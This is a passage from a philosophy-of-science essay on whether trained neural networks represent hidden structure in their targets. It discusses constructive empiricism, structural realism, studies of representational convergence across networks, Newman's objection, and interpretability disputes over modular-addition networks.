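Mitchell (2019), in *Instrumental Perspectivism*, also compares machine learning with an instrument, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, but asks when scientists should trust machine learning. Biologists use NMR to find the shapes of proteins. They place a protein solution in a strong magnetic field, which lines up the nuclei of its hydrogen atoms, and disturb the nuclei with a radio pulse. As the nuclei realign, they give off radio waves, which nearby nuclei shift slightly. From these shifts biologists work out the distances and angles between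 atoms.

Nobody can check an NMR result by looking at the atoms. According to Mitchell, scientists trust it because they have a theory of how the instrument works, because other laboratories get the same result, and because different instruments agree. An attempt at NMR in 1936 detected no signal, and a report of one in 1941 did not replicate well. Two laboratories succeeded in 1946. In 1970 Kurt Wüthrich showed that NMR on dissolved proteins and X-ray studies of crystals could give similar shapes. Biologists can also use NMR results to test rival shapes for a protein, because the theory behind NMR is about atomic nuclei in general and does not assume any particular shape.

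Mitchell argues that scientists should hold machine learning to the same standards, not that it already meets them. The advice is sensible, but it creates a problem for anyone who calls networks "only instruments" to avoid claims about hidden reality. A thermometer is reliable because mercury expands steadily as it warms, and that explanation works because it is true of mercury and heat. If a network is like a thermometer, its success should have the same kind of explanation.

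For Mitchell, the theory behind a machine learning instrument is an account of which learning rules suit which problems. Such an account might explain why training usually produces a network that does well on similar data, but not why one particular network responds to tumour cells and another to a hospital's dye. To explain a trained network the way the expansion of mercury explains a thermometer, we would need an account of what the network responds to and how that relates to the disease. Anyone who gives such an account is making claims about both the network's internals and the disease.

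An instrumentalist can correctly reply that people used thermometers before they had a correct theory of heat. They compared thermometers with one another and trusted those that agreed. A constructive empiricist can add that physicists may use the theory of mercury without believing all of it. But a record of agreement covers only the conditions in which people have made comparisons. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, and an explorer could not learn this from good readings taken on warmer days. The limits of a network are harder to find, since they depend on its training data. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes AI systems as measuring instruments that learn and warns of risks in delegating measurement and inference to them.

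### Models that need no theory

Termine and colleagues still call networks models but compare them with phenomenological models, which scientists fit to measurements without saying what produces the measurements. They find four features of such models in the philosophical literature and think trained networks share them all. A phenomenological model puts data into a convenient mathematical form without postulating a physical structure behind the data. Scientists start from measurements, adjust the mathematics independently of theory until it fits, and use the model to predict rather than explain.

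They contrast this with a standard model of epidemics, in which the infected share of a population, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI − γI.

Here S is the share of people who can still catch the disease, β measures how easily it spreads, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. Epidemiologists chose this form because of what they knew about infection, and they need data only to estimate β and γ. If β is 0.4 and γ is 0.1 per day, infections grow as long as S is above a quarter. People can build a network without such knowledge. For example, researchers who trained classifiers to separate cancer-causing mutations from neutral ones usually picked the cut-off between the two for technical reasons.

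Termine and colleagues call this kind of model-building "theory-indifferent". They hold that engineers don't have to use theory, though they sometimes do, as AlphaFold2's designers did. They agree with most philosophers that scientists need theory to use a network once they have it.

Even so, how people built a model is a poor guide to whether it is accurate. Kepler found his ellipses by fitting curves, and nobody gave the modular-addition network its rule. A realist can accept everything Termine and colleagues report about how networks are built and still deny that networks have the first mark, because the dispute is about whether a trained network contains a structure that matches its target.

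### Agnostic science

Napoletani, Panza and Struppa (2021), in *The Agnostic Structure of Data Science Methods*, go further and describe "agnostic science", a way of doing science without understanding the phenomena. Their main example is the DNA microarray, a grid of thousands of short DNA strands. Biologists wash a patient's messenger RNA, marked with a fluorescent dye, over the grid, and some spots glow more than others. A computer then looks for a function F of the brightness pattern X such that F(X) = 1 for patients with a disease and F(X) = 0 for the rest. The biologists may not know which molecules matter or why.

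Scientists who work like this choose mathematical methods for their power to organise data, not for any connection with the subject. Napoletani and colleagues call this "forcing", and they count the training of neural networks as an example. They do not count PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, although it also uses vast amounts of data. Nobody can follow each step of PageRank, but its designers knew what it would compute and why that might measure a page's importance.

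Their account of why blind methods succeed is the most direct attempt to do without realism about the target. They look at a rule that nearly all the methods follow, and reject the search for a correspondence between phenomena and the particular solutions the methods find. The rule is to run an algorithm until its output stops changing much, then accept the result or try another algorithm. They argue that this works only if the variables in the data depend strongly on one another and the relations among them persist across large data sets. They think biological, social and economic systems often meet these conditions.

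The account is tentative, as they acknowledge, and its rule does not distinguish a network that has learned to recognise tumours from one that has learned to recognise a hospital's dye. The second network also settles down during training, and brightness and disease may be strongly related in that hospital's slides. The conditions on data are also conditions on the world. If blind methods work only where lasting relations hold among the variables, their success is some evidence of such relations, even if no part of a network describes them individually.

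Critics have compared such methods with epicycles, the circles on circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the positions of planets. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* warns that AI is similarly offering neuroscience prediction without understanding. Napoletani, Panza and Struppa (2013), in *Processes Rather Than Descriptions?*, deny that the methods are equivalent to epicycles. But the instrumentalist can use the example of epicycles whichever side is right, because they predicted well for centuries even though no planet moves on them.

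### What a constructive empiricist should believe

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is more precise than the slogan that networks are only tools. In his view, accepting a theory involves believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to use it in further research. The belief in empirical adequacy applies easily to a network that forecasts rain. A constructive empiricist who fully accepts the network believes that its forecasts are right, within their usual margin of error, even where nobody has a rain gauge.

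AlphaFold2 is a harder case because the positions of atoms are unobservable. A constructive empiricist can believe only that the predicted shapes fit what people observe, such as the pattern of spots in an X-ray experiment. But predicting the spots from the positions of atoms requires the physics of X-rays, which AlphaFold2 does not provide. The network's output can therefore be empirically adequate only when combined with a theory.

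The distinction between observable and unobservable also differs from the distinction between a network's outputs and its hidden layers. Storms are observable, and anyone can print out GraphCast's activations, so a constructive empiricist could believe that the imagined pattern of activations that moved with a storm matched the storm. If researchers found a pattern in AlphaFold 3 that seemed to match the forces between atoms, the same person could remain agnostic about whether it did.

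Acceptance comes in degrees, which matters here because no network is right about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Healey's objection that scientists accept theories they know do not fit all the observations. A constructive empiricist can answer that scientists accept these theories only in part. Similarly, a meteorologist can rely on GraphCast for an ordinary week and trust it much less in record-breaking heat.

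None of this supports the prediction-only claim. Van Fraassen thinks theories matter to working scientists mainly because good experiments are hard to design without them. On his account, Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge depended on atomic theory, because it filled in a value the theory had left open. In *Defending constructive empiricism*, Van Dyck (2026) reconstructs the positive case for the view as the claim that it offers the best interpretation of scientific practice. That claim doesn't support abolishing the theories scientists use.

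### Success on new kinds of input

Instrumentalists can explain a network's success on familiar inputs by its training. They have more to explain when it succeeds on new kinds of input, because training did not select it for success on those. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument*, however, argues that if selection explains why we have successful theories, nobody also has to explain why any particular one succeeds.

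As in Dawid and Hartmann's lottery, that answer works only if researchers tried many networks. Suppose a network that relies on one hospital's dye has a one in five chance of doing well at any other hospital, independently of the others. Its chance of doing well at four other hospitals is 1 in 625. Among 10,000 such networks, about 16 would do well at all four by coincidence, but if researchers tried only ten, coincidence would be a poor explanation of one success.

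Arthur Fine suggested another answer, that the empirical adequacy of theories explains their success. Leplin objected that this either collapses into realism or explains nothing. *Antirealist Explanations of the Success of Science* argues that Fine's idea is more promising than Leplin allowed. For a network, however, it explains almost nothing. Saying that a network gets new slides right because it is right about slides in general does not tell a doctor whether to expect the same accuracy at a fifth hospital.

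A useful explanation, as with the second hospital, has to name a shared pattern that the network responds to, such as crowded dark shapes where there is cancer. Instrumentalists who offer this explanation have given up the strict no-content claim, because the explanation implies that something in the network corresponds to something in the images. But they can keep the no-evidence claim if it covers only unobservable things, since anyone can see the shapes in an image. A constructive empiricist can believe that the network detects these shapes without believing, as a realist does, that they are the nuclei of cancer cells.

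## Whether agreement between networks supports realism about structure

Structural realism is a compromise between scientific realism and its rivals. Its supporters think science gets the relations among unobservable things right but may be wrong about what those things are.

Worrall proposed the view in 1989, and his main example was Fresnel's theory of light. When light strikes glass, some of it bounces back. Let i be the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, Fresnel's equation is

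reflected amplitude / incoming amplitude = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r).

If i is 45°, ordinary glass bends the light to an r of about 28°. The ratio is about −0.30, and the glass reflects about 9 percent of the light's energy. Fresnel thought the equation related the amplitudes of vibrations in the ether. Maxwell's theory kept the equation but treated the amplitudes as strengths of an electric field. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. A structural realist can therefore grant Laudan that there is no ether and still explain why Fresnel's theory worked. Some structural realists hold only that structure is all we can know. Others, including the philosopher James Ladyman, hold that the world itself is fundamentally structural.

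Structural realism suits networks because a trained network contains relations among activations but no account of what anything is. Networks with different parameters can also share the same relations. Culcu classified none of five machine learning papers as structural realist, but one well-known hypothesis in the field comes close to that view.

### The argument from agreement

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with training data as the shadows. The paper relates its hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

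Independently trained networks come to arrange their inputs in similar ways. A realist can argue that the best explanation is that each network has captured a structure in the world, so the arrangement they share probably matches that structure. Physicists found similar reasoning persuasive in the early twentieth century, when Jean Perrin pointed out that very different experiments gave nearly the same figure for the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance. Such agreement would be a strange coincidence if there were no molecules.

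The no-miracles argument supports at most the overall accuracy of a network. This argument has the advantage of identifying what in particular might be accurate, namely the arrangement that the networks share.

### How researchers measure agreement

Suppose that two networks each turn a picture into a single number:

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
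| Network B | 50 | 46 | 60 | 20 | 5 |

The two networks arrange the pictures similarly, although their numbers look unrelated. In both, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the lorry. The horse's nearest neighbour is the dog in A but the cat in B. The networks therefore agree on the nearest neighbour of four pictures out of five, a score of 0.8. By chance they would agree on one in four on average, because each picture has four possible neighbours.

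The two networks agree less on distances. The car and the lorry are twice as far apart as the cat and the dog in network A, but almost four times as far apart in network B.

Real networks turn an input into hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers usually compare an input's ten nearest neighbours instead of one, and the score is the average share of neighbours that two networks have in common. To compare a vision network with a language network, researchers use captioned pictures and check whether the neighbours of a picture match the neighbours of its caption.

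Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks arranged pictures in more similar ways. They also found that better language networks agreed more with vision networks. But the highest score between a language network and a vision network was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

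### What the networks might converge on

They also offered a proof for an idealised world. Imagine a network that learns to tell pairs of things that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to two things a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10 percent of scenes, they would appear together in 1 percent by chance. If they appear together in 5 percent, that is 5 times the chance rate, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for text, so networks trained on either will end up with the same similarities.

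Real pictures and captions do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues admit that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech."

Even in the ideal case, the networks converge only on a record of which events occur together. The formula for the similarity between two events is symmetric, so rain and umbrellas would be just as similar if umbrellas caused rain. Huh and colleagues also allow that an "event" in their proof may be just a label for matching observations, with no physical meaning. A constructive empiricist could accept all of this where the events are observable. A realist needs a stronger result to show that networks match the causes of events.

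### Corrected measures and larger samples

Later tests have weakened the evidence for the hypothesis and made it clearer what converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which large networks can appear to agree more than they do. Measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities among inputs can give even unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of activations in a layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

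Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and then finding the best score again. They repeated this many times and set a threshold that shuffled data exceed only about 5 percent of the time. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. With an observed score of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.02, for example, it is about 0.14.

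On 204 pairs of vision and language networks, the correction removed most of the apparent convergence in measures of the whole pattern. For one common measure of this kind, the correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When agreement was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

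*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison mixed up two differences. Measures of shared neighbours are local and consider only which items are related, whereas the measures of the whole pattern also depend on numerical distances. The paper therefore introduced a measure that covers the whole arrangement without comparing the distances themselves. For each network, it joins all the items using the set of links with the shortest total length, then counts the links that the two networks share. In the earlier example, network A links cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car and car to lorry. Network B links lorry to car, car to dog, dog to cat and cat to horse. They share two links out of four.

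On the same 204 pairs, this measure rose with network size much as shared neighbours did. When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, scores fell at both scales. Some fall was inevitable because the test was harder but, more tellingly, larger networks' tendency to agree more also weakened as the requirement became stricter.

That pattern fits the structural realist's expectation that relations survive when other things differ. But a ranking of which pictures are neighbours is a much weaker kind of structure than Fresnel's equations, which give exact amplitudes.

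It may also be coarse. Both studies used 1,024 pictures with captions, so the ten nearest neighbours made up about 1 percent of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million. A small collection may have few pictures of cars, so the same ones are a car's nearest neighbours in both networks. In a large collection, the nearest neighbours in the vision network are cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language network are captions about the same model of car. The score between a vision and a language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means that the two shared less than one neighbour in a hundred. The score stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection so that it always held 1 percent of the items.

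Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fine structure was not just noise. Longer captions narrowed the gap between vision and language, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that, in recent language models, the earlier trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text but not on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

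This result is awkward for the realist's argument, because agreement between networks is better evidence of a structure in the world when they learned in more independent ways, much as Perrin's experiments used independent methods. But networks agree in detail mostly when they learned from the same kind of data, and agree only on broad categories when one learned from pictures and the other from text.

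### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Pictures and captions are a poor test of realism about the unobservable. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for chemistry, materials science or biology. Some take molecules as input, either as strings of letters and symbols or as the positions of their atoms, and others take proteins. The comparison used only the last hidden layer of each model, which avoids inflating the measured agreement by searching for the best pair of layers.

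Agreement between models that take strings as input and models that take atomic positions was stronger than agreement between Huh and colleagues' vision and language networks. Agreement between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was nearly twice as strong as the best case for small molecules. Among models of materials, the more accurately a model predicted energies, the more similar it was to the most accurate model. Edamadaka and colleagues took these results to suggest that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

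Their other results count against such a broad conclusion. For materials like those in the training data, models trained on the same data set were more alike than models with the same design. For example, an eSEN model and an EqV2 model trained on the same large collection of materials agreed more closely than two eSEN models trained on different collections.

For large molecules unlike the training data, the models' design mattered more than the data they were trained on. Almost all the models predicted badly on these molecules, yet they represented nearly the same information about them, and all left out features that matter. When measured by the whole arrangement of their representations, the models agreed more on these unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials. Models can therefore agree because they all fail to represent important features.

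Accurate models did not always agree. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its internal representation of them differed from those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that what it learned applies only to a narrow range of chemistry. A model closer to the consensus did beat it on a more varied test, which supports their explanation, though this is only one case.

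A further difficulty is that the materials models learned from energies that researchers had calculated with density functional theory, an approximate way of working out how electrons behave. If the approximation has systematic errors, the models can converge on those errors too.

### Other explanations of the agreement

Shared data may explain much of the agreement. If ten networks all learned to recognise tumours from one hospital's slides, they might all group the slides by the colour of the dye. The more often networks would agree without matching the disease, the less their agreement supports a match. Suppose the prior probability of a match is 0.5, and networks that match the disease agree 90 percent of the time. If networks that rely on the dye agree 80 percent of the time, agreement raises the probability of a match only to about 0.53. If they agree 10 percent of the time, because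 each learned from a different hospital's slides, agreement raises the probability to 0.9.

Networks may also agree because they share a design, as the results for unfamiliar molecules illustrate. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that methods succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips, and that researchers often aim for systems that work the way people do.

People also choose what to record, photographing what interests them and writing captions about what they notice. Huh and colleagues report that the arrangement of colours in language networks resembles both human judgements of colour and an arrangement calculated from which colours occur together in photographs. But engineers design cameras to suit human eyes, so the photographs are not a fully independent source.

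Human choices also affect training more directly. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), researchers trained language networks to predict one "view" of a thing from another, so someone had to decide what counted as two views of the same thing. When the views were badly chosen, more data did not lead the networks to a common structure. Their agreement with a vision network stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 as the data grew from 0.41 million to 50.9 million images, whereas it rose from 0.090 to 0.115 when the views were good.

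Researchers could separate these explanations by experiment. To test whether agreement comes from shared data or shared design, they can train each of two designs on each of two data sets and see which of the four networks agree, much as the comparison of eSEN and EqV2 did. Separating the effect of shared data from that of the world is harder, because two data sets may share a flaw. Researchers could train one network on calculated energies and another on laboratory measurements, then compare them on molecules in neither training set. They could also simulate a world whose structure they know, add the same distortion to all the data recorded from it, and check whether networks trained on those data converge on the real structure or the distorted one.

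Such a test might also find no single structure. Liu and colleagues' networks all predicted planetary orbits well, but some encoded the gravitational force and others encoded the orbit's elliptical shape. Both structures exist in nature, so accurate networks need not converge on one of them.

### Newman's objection

Even if an experiment ruled out every rival explanation, the realist would still have to say what it means for the world to share a network's structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that sharing a structure can mean almost nothing. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world.

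Any five coins can be given the same nearest-neighbour structure that network A gives the five pictures. We label the coins "cat", "dog", "horse", "car" and "lorry", and define a relation that holds between two coins whenever the network makes the pictures with those labels neighbours. The only fact about the coins that matters is that there are five. Someone who says only that *some* relation among the coins has this structure is therefore saying just that there are enough coins. Similarly, if a realist claims only that some relation among molecules mirrors the relations among a network's activations, the claim is true whenever there are enough molecules.

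The objection does not make agreement between networks trivial, because researchers decide in advance which caption goes with which picture and measure distances the networks actually compute. When Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, the scores fell to chance, which shows that the result depends on the pairing. The objection does apply to the further step from the networks to the world, because nobody has fixed that relation. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers do not yet agree on what object the representations converge to.

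A realist can answer Newman's objection by specifying the relation before examining the network. For example, the claim that molecules represented close together in a network take similar amounts of energy to pull apart could easily be false. Specifying the relation goes beyond pure structure, which is a problem for someone who thinks we can know only structure, but not for a realist about the target.

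Another answer, given by Williams, is to require that the network use the correspondence. The relation invented for the coins would not qualify, because no network's success depends on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* similarly suggests that a better version of the Platonic hypothesis would take into account how networks use their representations in a task. It objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, but accepts a more modest reading on which models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data.

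### Modal structure

Ladyman's version of structural realism suggests a different addition. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt hold that science represents modal structure, which concerns what can or must happen as well as what does. They use the term broadly to include causes, laws and statistical regularities. The sign that a model represents modal structure is that it is projectible, meaning that it keeps predicting new cases correctly.

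A realist can use this to reply to the coin example. The invented relation is only a list of pairs, so it implies nothing about a sixth coin. A relation that lets a network place new molecules correctly is more than a list.

Models can capture modal structure to different degrees. An ancient earth-centred model captured a little, because it predicted where planets would appear. Kepler's model captured more. It implies that Venus must show a full set of phases, like the moon, because Venus orbits inside the earth's path. Newton's theory added the force of gravity. Ladyman and Nefdt say that successful prediction does not imply that a model represents modal structure accurately, but that realists take lasting success as a sign that it does.

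They apply this to large language models, which they regard as good models of their training text. They argue that this text must have modal structure, because otherwise nobody could predict it, and that its structure cannot be wholly independent of the structure of language. They are more cautious about whether the networks model language itself. One piece of evidence they cite is an experiment by Kallini and colleagues, who altered English sentences by rules, some of which no human language follows. A small language model struggled with the languages that people could not speak. The network may therefore have captured something about which languages are possible, as well as which sentences people happen to write.

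The philosopher Gabe Dupre would resist the further inference to the mental grammar that many linguists study. For instance, people write "Met Poppy at the office" without a subject, but Dupre denies that such sentences correspond directly to rules of that grammar. A network that predicts text well has to learn whatever people write, regardless of why they write it. Ladyman and Nefdt reply that many linguists do not define linguistics as the study of a mental grammar, and that a model can capture some of a thing's structure without capturing its mechanism.

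The reply is reasonable, but it shows that the minimal claim requires little. If an earth-centred model has some modal structure, so does the copying tide predictor, and an instrumentalist can accept that both do. The claim becomes more demanding when a realist specifies which possibilities a network should get right, such as how a molecule's energy would change if one of its atoms were a different element.

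*The Modelling Structure of AI-Based Science* (Ratti, Ladyman and Termine, 2026), a draft book, treats machine learning models as technical artefacts with five levels of abstraction and uses the levels to explain what the models can represent. Distinguishing levels also helps clarify what agreement between networks is evidence for. Two networks might place the same molecules near each other but reach that arrangement by different algorithms. Their agreement would then be evidence about how molecules resemble one another, but not evidence that either algorithm matches a process in nature.

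## How the answer depends on access to the internals

Two networks that place the same molecules near each other may still use different algorithms. Whether someone can tell depends on what they can examine. A member of the public may see only a network's answers, while the engineers who trained it can also look up its training examples, print every parameter and activation, and change any of them.

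| What someone can examine | Strongest claim about the internals | Strongest claim about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Some methods are impossible | The predictions are right |
| Outputs and training data | The network has not merely stored its examples | The predictions hold for new kinds of case |
| All parameters and activations | A described structure is present | The structure corresponds to something scientists have measured |
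| The same, with the power to change them | The network uses the structure | Its success depends on the correspondence |

Even the claim in the bottom right corner requires measurements of the target. As Oh and Jin argued, studying the network alone is never enough.

### What the answers leave open

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses sensibly by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour where one side always makes sense. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's next remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence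 of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

Block imagined a machine that converses by searching a list, and concluded that intelligence depends on how a system processes information as well as on its behaviour. He allowed that the processing need not be human, and imagined Martians who are as intelligent as people but think by different mechanisms. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, explains its lack of intelligence. But a realist needs only the weaker point that searching a list could produce the same answers as a very different process, and the objection does not refute that.

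No real network could be a complete lookup table for a large task. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, and the version of ESM-2 that Pizzochero and Ratti tested has 650 million parameters. So someone who knows only a network's size and its answers can rule out a complete lookup table, but many other methods remain possible.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied simple networks that receive the position of a pixel and return its colour, so one picture shows everything a network does. One of the networks evolved in an open-ended search and draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another in the usual way to draw the same skull. They made a picture of each hidden node's activations and found that the two networks built up the image in radically different ways. The evolved network came close to having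 one component for each aspect of the image, while the trained one split and mixed those aspects across its components. When the researchers changed the weights, networks of the more orderly kind were also much better at varying the underlying concepts in a picture.

*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a similar pair of networks that draw a butterfly. The pictures are nearly identical, but the trained network's activation patterns are asymmetric and do not follow the butterfly's main structures. If the target is the picture, the evolved network's internals match it much better, though this is almost undetectable from the outputs. These are toy networks, so they show that such a gap can exist but not how common it is in networks that scientists use.

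Knowing a network's training data narrows the possible explanations of its answers. Freeborn's modular-addition network eventually got almost every sum right, including the 40 percent of pairs that Freeborn had kept out of training. Someone who knows which pairs those were can conclude from the answers alone that the network did more than store its examples. Without that knowledge, they couldn't rule out that it had memorized the answers.

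Outputs can also count against a claim about the target. Buijsman and Durán quote biologists who point out that AlphaFold can accurately predict the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, even though in nature the chain would never take this shape on its own or without haem, the iron-containing molecule it carries. A system that worked out the fold from the forces involved would need to take haem into account, and AlphaFold did not learn from such molecules.

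### Two ways to add on a circle

Researchers with complete access to a network can still disagree about which algorithm it uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One gave every position the same fixed attention, while the other learned its attention weights. Both learned to place the numbers around circles, as on a clock face, but Zhong and colleagues argued that the two networks then added the numbers in different ways.

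For example, both algorithms can add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, where 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The "pizza" algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two positions, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1.

A network gives each possible answer c a score and chooses the highest. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores for a + b are

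clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are normally highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, so the algorithm can't add them using that circle alone. A network can get around this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

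Someone who sees only the chosen answers could not tell the algorithms apart, but someone who sees all the scores might. Network A's scores for correct answers depended strongly on the difference between a and b, as the pizza formula implies, and network B's did not. How much a user can learn from outputs alone therefore depends on how much of the output they receive.

Zhong and colleagues also examined the networks' internals, calculating how the scores would respond to small changes in the vectors for a and b. The pizza algorithm should respond in the same way to both, while the clock algorithm generally should not. The two responses were 99.37 percent similar in network A and 33.36 percent similar in network B. The researchers then altered the networks so that each could use only one circle. Network A got only 32.8 percent of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between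 a and b, while network B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. They concluded that A used the pizza algorithm and B the clock.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the same two networks and reached a different conclusion. They grouped all the nodes that responded to the same frequency, rather than studying nodes one at a time, and looked at the shape of each group's activity across all the sums. In both networks this was the disc that the pizza algorithm predicts, and two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation. The two designs were also nearly indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that both designs learn the same algorithm and that the clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal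 Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one abstract algorithm in both kinds of network, despite differences in detail.

The later work has the advantage of a much larger sample, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured between their two networks remain. The dispute is partly about whether such differences amount to different algorithms. The answer depends on how abstractly one describes an algorithm, and knowing every number in a network does not settle how abstract the description should be.

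The disagreement matters less for realism about the target. Both sides find numbers arranged on circles, which matches the way modular addition returns to 0 after 58. But researchers could recognise the match because mathematicians already understood modular addition. Researchers studying a protein network often lack a complete account of the target to compare it with.

### Numbers that people can read but not understand

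An engineer can print any parameter of a network but usually has no detailed theory of what it contributes. This makes parameters harder to interpret than electrons, which physicists cannot see but whose behavior they can explain with a detailed theory.

Philosophers often call this problem epistemic opacity, a term from work on computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that matter for justifying its result. The process is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. For example, a proof is opaque in the ordinary sense to a student who has not yet read it, while a large simulation is essentially opaque to a person who wants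 to check every step.

Having all the details of a system may not help us understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and produces a huge amount of tape, in which nobody would know how to find turbulence or temperature. A printout of a network's activations presents a similar problem, except that physicists already have the concept of turbulence, while a network may use a property that nobody has named.

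Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency into three kinds:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt data from a telescope carried by a balloon, and someone who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly could still miss the error. An engineer who has a neural network's weights and an input can trace the response of every node. But the trace does not explain why the network classified an image as it did, or how much each node contributed, so the engineer lacks functional transparency.

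Creel also corrects Humphreys's emphasis on the speed of computers. Even a simple calculation happens too fast for anyone to follow, but a person can study the record afterwards. Size is a more serious obstacle. Reading out 650 million parameters at one per second would take more than 20 years, and the reader would then have to work out how the parts act together. That difficulty remained even in the small modular-addition networks.

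A post on the blog Crooked Timber treats opacity as a practical trade-off between the value of a result and the effort of following the steps that led to it. It adds that human minds are often opaque to one another in the same sense. That is a good reason not to reject every opaque source of information. But a realist about a network's internals needs a view about how they represent the subject, whereas we can trust a colleague's judgement without any view about how her neurons do.

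### Which side of van Fraassen's line parameters fall on

Constructive empiricists need to know whether a network's parameters are observable, because accepting a theory commits them to believing only its claims about observable things. As Humphreys notes, van Fraassen's view ties observability to human senses. A computer stores a parameter as a physical state of a chip, which nobody can see. But the same number can appear as digits on a page, and a person could calculate a small network's output by hand.

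Van Fraassen might reply that an engineer observes a printout and not the parameter, just as a biologist with a microscope observes an image and not the cell. The comparison is imperfect because a cell has many properties that its image leaves out, while printed digits can give a parameter exactly. Someone who copied a network onto paper and followed the same steps would carry out the same calculation where anyone could see it.

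Claims about a network's numbers are therefore close to claims about observable things, even if claims about the charges in a chip are not. This holds even for large networks whose calculations nobody will ever write out, since constructive empiricists already accept beliefs about observable events that nobody will ever record. So a constructive empiricist can be a realist about the internals, believing that a network contains and uses a certain structure, while remaining agnostic about whether that structure matches the forces between atoms.

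Van Fraassen's distinction between observable and unobservable things separates electrons from a network's printed parameters, but it does not explain why networks are hard to understand. People can see the digits and still not know what, if anything, the digits represent.

### Whether accuracy requires transparency

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel think scientists can infer that a network is accurate without understanding it any better than they do now. AlphaFold2's designers know how they built it, but its parameters are hard to translate into principles that people can grasp. According to the no-miracles argument, AlphaFold2's success still makes it likely that the network represents proteins accurately overall. This gives scientists a reason to investigate how it represents them, which the argument leaves open.

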